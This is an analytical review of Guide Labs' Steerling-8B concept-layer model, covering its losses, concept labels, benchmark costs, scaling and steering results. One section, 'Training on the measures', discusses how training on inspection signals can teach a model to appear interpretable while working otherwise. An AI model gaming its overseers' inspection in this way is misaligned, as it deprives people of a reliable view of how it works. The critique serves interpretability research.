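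The penalty also compares only the two blocks, not the concepts within each one. The loss would not change if "cooking" and "recipes" always had the same score, or if two discovered concepts were identical, so a low value is not evidence that the concepts are disentangled from one another. The concept vectors cannot all be perpendicular either, because there are 33,732 labelled ones in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The design gives each direction a label, but concepts still share directions, although Guide Labs writes that the design "sidesteps superposition by construction".

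The penalty also does not remove unrelated information from the labelled scores, because in the main training run it adjusts only the discovered head. If the "sports" score also encoded gender, the penalty would push the discovered concepts to avoid encoding gender and leave the "sports" score unchanged.

Finally, the loss has no natural scale. In the example with u = k, halving both k and u divides the loss by 16, although they remain perfectly correlated. Repeating the three tokens to make a batch of six raises the loss from 2 to 3.2. A fall in the loss may mean that the two parts share less information, or only that their vectors have become shorter.

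### Where the names come from

Guide Labs generated its concept library, Atlas, mostly automatically. Mistral-Small, an open-weight language model, tagged 44 million short passages, producing about 14 million different tags. The company grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded those that Mistral-Small classified as incoherent, used the model to name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. The company also added 126 labels for tone, references to demographic groups, and topics relevant to alignment. It then trained a smaller network to assign the concepts to text and used it to label 11 billion passages. About 38 per cent of the concepts belong to science, 15 per cent each to technology and social science, and 8 per cent to medicine.

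These labels are noisy. Mistral-Small rated how well the smaller network's labels fitted new passages, on a scale where 2 means "weakly present" and 3 "moderately present". The average was 2.94, compared with 3.50 for concepts taken directly from the original tags. Humans rated small samples of the tags and concepts about 0.4 higher than Mistral-Small did, so the labels may be somewhat better than their average suggests. Still, a unit that reproduced its labels perfectly would often respond to text that has little to do with its name.

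To test whether people recognise the concepts, Guide Labs listed, for each of 100 concepts, words that occur much more often in passages labelled with that concept than in other text. Nine people saw only the words, wrote a name for them and rated from 1 to 5 whether they formed a recognisable concept. They judged the words recognisable as a concept (a rating of 4 or 5) in 55 per cent of 303 responses, borderline in 27 per cent and incoherent in 17 per cent.

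Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the word lists of 34 concepts, without knowing who or what had written each name.

| Name | Average fit, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Machine label | 3.98 |
| Label written by another participant | 3.50 |
| Name of a different concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| Name of a neighbouring concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

The machine labels' advantage was larger for word lists that people had found coherent (about 0.5) than for incoherent ones (0.2), which suggests that the labels describe real patterns rather than just sounding plausible. The study is good evidence that a language model can name a cluster of text as well as a person can, at least from a list of words. But the word lists came from the labelled corpus, not from Steerling-8B's activations, so Guide Labs could have run the same study without training the model. The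 study therefore doesn't test whether the model's units match their names.

### The cost in capability

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens. It averaged 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics, roughly 10 per cent below the average of about 58 for six open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. It slightly beat LLaMA 2 7B (48.2) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3) but scored well below OLMo 2 7B (67.3). On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, it scored 46.4, while the four strongest models scored between 63.7 and 65.9. All six are older models, so these results don't show how a concept layer would affect a frontier model in late 2026.

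Comparisons with other models also can't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance, because those models differ in data and architecture. To measure it, Guide Labs trained small models with and without the layer. It concludes that interpretability reduces performance by a small amount that does not grow with scale. The evidence is encouraging but limited. Curves fitted to the small concept models predicted a validation loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, fairly close to the actual 2.72. However, the concept layer makes up about 89 per cent of the smallest model's parameters and only 4 per cent of Steerling-8B's, and Guide Labs accepts that this probably exaggerates how fast the small concept models improve with size. It has also not reported an 8-billion-parameter model with the same training but no concept layer, which would allow a direct comparison.

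### Does interpretability improve with scale?

Guide Labs tracked four measures. Two are the concept loss and the independence loss on new text. *Concept contribution* is the share of the logit that comes from concepts and not from the residual, ignoring signs:

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|).

*Known concept alignment* tests whether a labelled concept's vector promotes words that fit the concept. Mistral-Small receives the concept's name, its description and the words its vector promotes most, and rates the match from 1 to 5.

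All four improved with compute in both small ordinary next-word predictors and small diffusion models. The table gives the share of variation that the fitted curves explain (R²) and compares the diffusion curves' predictions with the final Steerling-8B's results.

| Measure | R², next-word | R², diffusion | Predicted for 8B | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
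| Independence loss (lower is better) | 0.51 | 0.73 | 2.19 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.919 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | 0.56 | 0.64 | 3.87 | 3.77 |

The fits leave between a quarter and a half of the variation unexplained. The small models span only about a thirtyfold range of compute, and Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of them. Given these limits, the predictions for contribution and alignment are reasonably close.

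The concept loss of 0.002 is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all the concepts are absent from any given passage. In Guide Labs' test, the labelling network assigned about eight concepts to each passage. If the loss is an average over all 33,732 concepts, as its small size suggests, a model that gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would score about 0.0023. Guide Labs' release post has better evidence, an AUC of 96.2 per cent for detecting labelled concepts in new text.

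During the 8-billion-parameter run, all three measures eventually worsened as training used more compute. Alignment peaked near 4 in the first third and then fell, while the concept loss rose slowly after an early drop. The independence loss stayed low for two-thirds of the run, then rose sharply to about 2.7. Guide Labs attributes this rise to a schedule that hid too many words late in training, together with less use of the true labels. Mid-training reduced the loss from 1.91 to 1.55, partly through an added penalty on covariance between the labelled part and the residual. None of this had appeared in the small models, so the measures depend on the details of training as well as on scale.

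### How much runs through labelled concepts

Guide Labs reports a concept contribution of 0.876 for labelled and discovered concepts together, and gives no figure for the labelled ones alone. The measure would be 0.875 if the labelled concepts contributed 1 to a logit, the discovered ones 6 and the residual 1. It would be the same if the labelled concepts contributed 6 and the discovered ones 1. The model could therefore be making most of its predictions through concepts that nobody named in advance.

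Ignoring signs can also mislead. If the labelled part contributes 3, the discovered part −3 and the residual 1, the concept contribution is 0.86, even though the two concept parts cancel and the logit equals the residual's share. A more direct test is to delete the residual from the trained model. Guide Labs reports that this had only a small effect on several benchmarks, which is good evidence that the model's performance on them does not depend mainly on the residual. Deleting the discovered part as well would show how well the model performs with only the labelled concepts.

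The discovered concepts therefore matter a great deal for interpreting the model. Once the model is trained, Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names each one from the words it promotes. Examples include British spellings, words for "you" in six languages, and typing errors. Most discovered concepts score about 0.20 to 0.30 on a measure of coherence computed from the model, and most labelled ones about 0.35 to 0.45, with much overlap. A language model rated the two groups about equally crisp.

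These names are post-hoc explanations, and a list of top words can suggest a neater meaning than the unit has. The discovered concepts are also not uniquely determined. To save memory, Guide Labs restricted all 101,196 of their vectors to a space of 256 dimensions. Many different sets of concepts can then add up to the same û, and no labels determine which set the model should use. Two training runs could produce the same predictions but attribute them to different discovered concepts.

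### Training on the measures

simulus, in *simulus shortform*, objected to the release that a loss tying internal activations to labelled concepts "could make the model appear interpretable" without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The post calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a name for training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it. Doing so can teach the model to satisfy the inspection while working in some other way.

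The objection applies to three of the four measures. Two are training losses, and the third, concept contribution, is pushed up by both the reconstruction loss and the random removal of the residual. Improvement on these three shows that training achieved its targets, which is the first step of the five-step claim. Alignment is different because no loss in the main training run rewarded a concept's vector for promoting suitable words. Mid-training did include such a loss, but alignment was already 3.73 beforehand and rose only to 3.77. The alignment score is the best evidence that the names describe something the model learned on its own. This evidence would be stronger if the judge were not Mistral-Small, which also wrote the tags and named the concepts.

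Guide Labs could train a small model on shuffled concept labels as a control, similar to the random gene pathways of Caranzano and colleagues. If concept contribution stayed near 0.88, the figure would not be evidence that the named concepts matter.

### Steering the model

If a concept's vector represents the concept it is named for, adding it to the hidden states should make the model write about that concept. Guide Labs tested this on 72 concepts. Mistral-Small scored each text from 0 to 2 for how strongly the concept was present and, separately, for quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two averages.

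| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, before mid-training | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt, before mid-training | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, before mid-training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering works on average, and it brings out the concept more strongly than a prompt does. But before mid-training, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly Guide Labs added their vectors. The company attributes this to the absence of such additions in the model's earlier training. Mid-training therefore included short phases that rewarded the model for responding to them. Even after mid-training, the combined score for steering only matched that of a simple prompt on the earlier version of the model.

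The exact linear split doesn't guarantee that steering will work, because Guide Labs adds the vector in earlier layers, and the layers after that are nonlinear. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows that scaling or summing steering vectors can have unexpected effects in ordinary language models. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers towards a different task at each of four strengths, and found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one. Editing a score in the concept layer avoids this problem for the next word, because only a linear step follows.

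Guide Labs has also used the layer to block harmful answers. Its *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that suppressing concepts and copying the concept scores of a refusal reduced harmful responses to a set of dangerous prompts from 80 to 29 per cent. This demonstrates control over the output, but it is weak evidence about individual concepts, because copying all of a refusal's scores should produce a refusal whatever each score means. The company says it has only begun to test the method's reliability.

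*Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an outside study, replaced Steerling-8B's predicted concept scores with chosen values and applied other methods to the ordinary model Qwen 2.5 7B. It concluded that these methods cannot correct language models' errors, even when the information needed is present inside the model. The study describes Steerling-8B's concept library as medical, but only 8 per cent of the concepts belong to medicine, so they may have suited the task poorly. The result counts against a practical benefit that Guide Labs advertises. It is less relevant to whether the concepts are named correctly, since a user can know that a concept is active without knowing which score to change, or to what value.

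### The layers before the concepts

The concept layer explains only the last step of a prediction. The 32 transformer layers that compute h are as opaque as those of any other model, so a reader cannot tell why a particular concept received a high score. If "Risk and Danger" contributes to an answer about savings, the reader can see that its score was high, but not whether that was due to the user's situation or just the word "stock". Guide Labs offers a method for estimating which words in the prompt influenced an output, but this does not reveal the computation in between. The company writes that it does not claim "that the entire model is human-understandable".

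The limit matters most when the model has to work out the answer. Each labelled concept has one fixed vector, so "arithmetic" raises the same words in the same proportions whatever the sum is. If the model correctly completes 17 + 25 with 42, the preference for 42 over 43 must come from the balance of many other scores, from the discovered concepts or from the residual. A user would see that the model was doing arithmetic, but would have to look in the earlier layers to find out how it got the answer.
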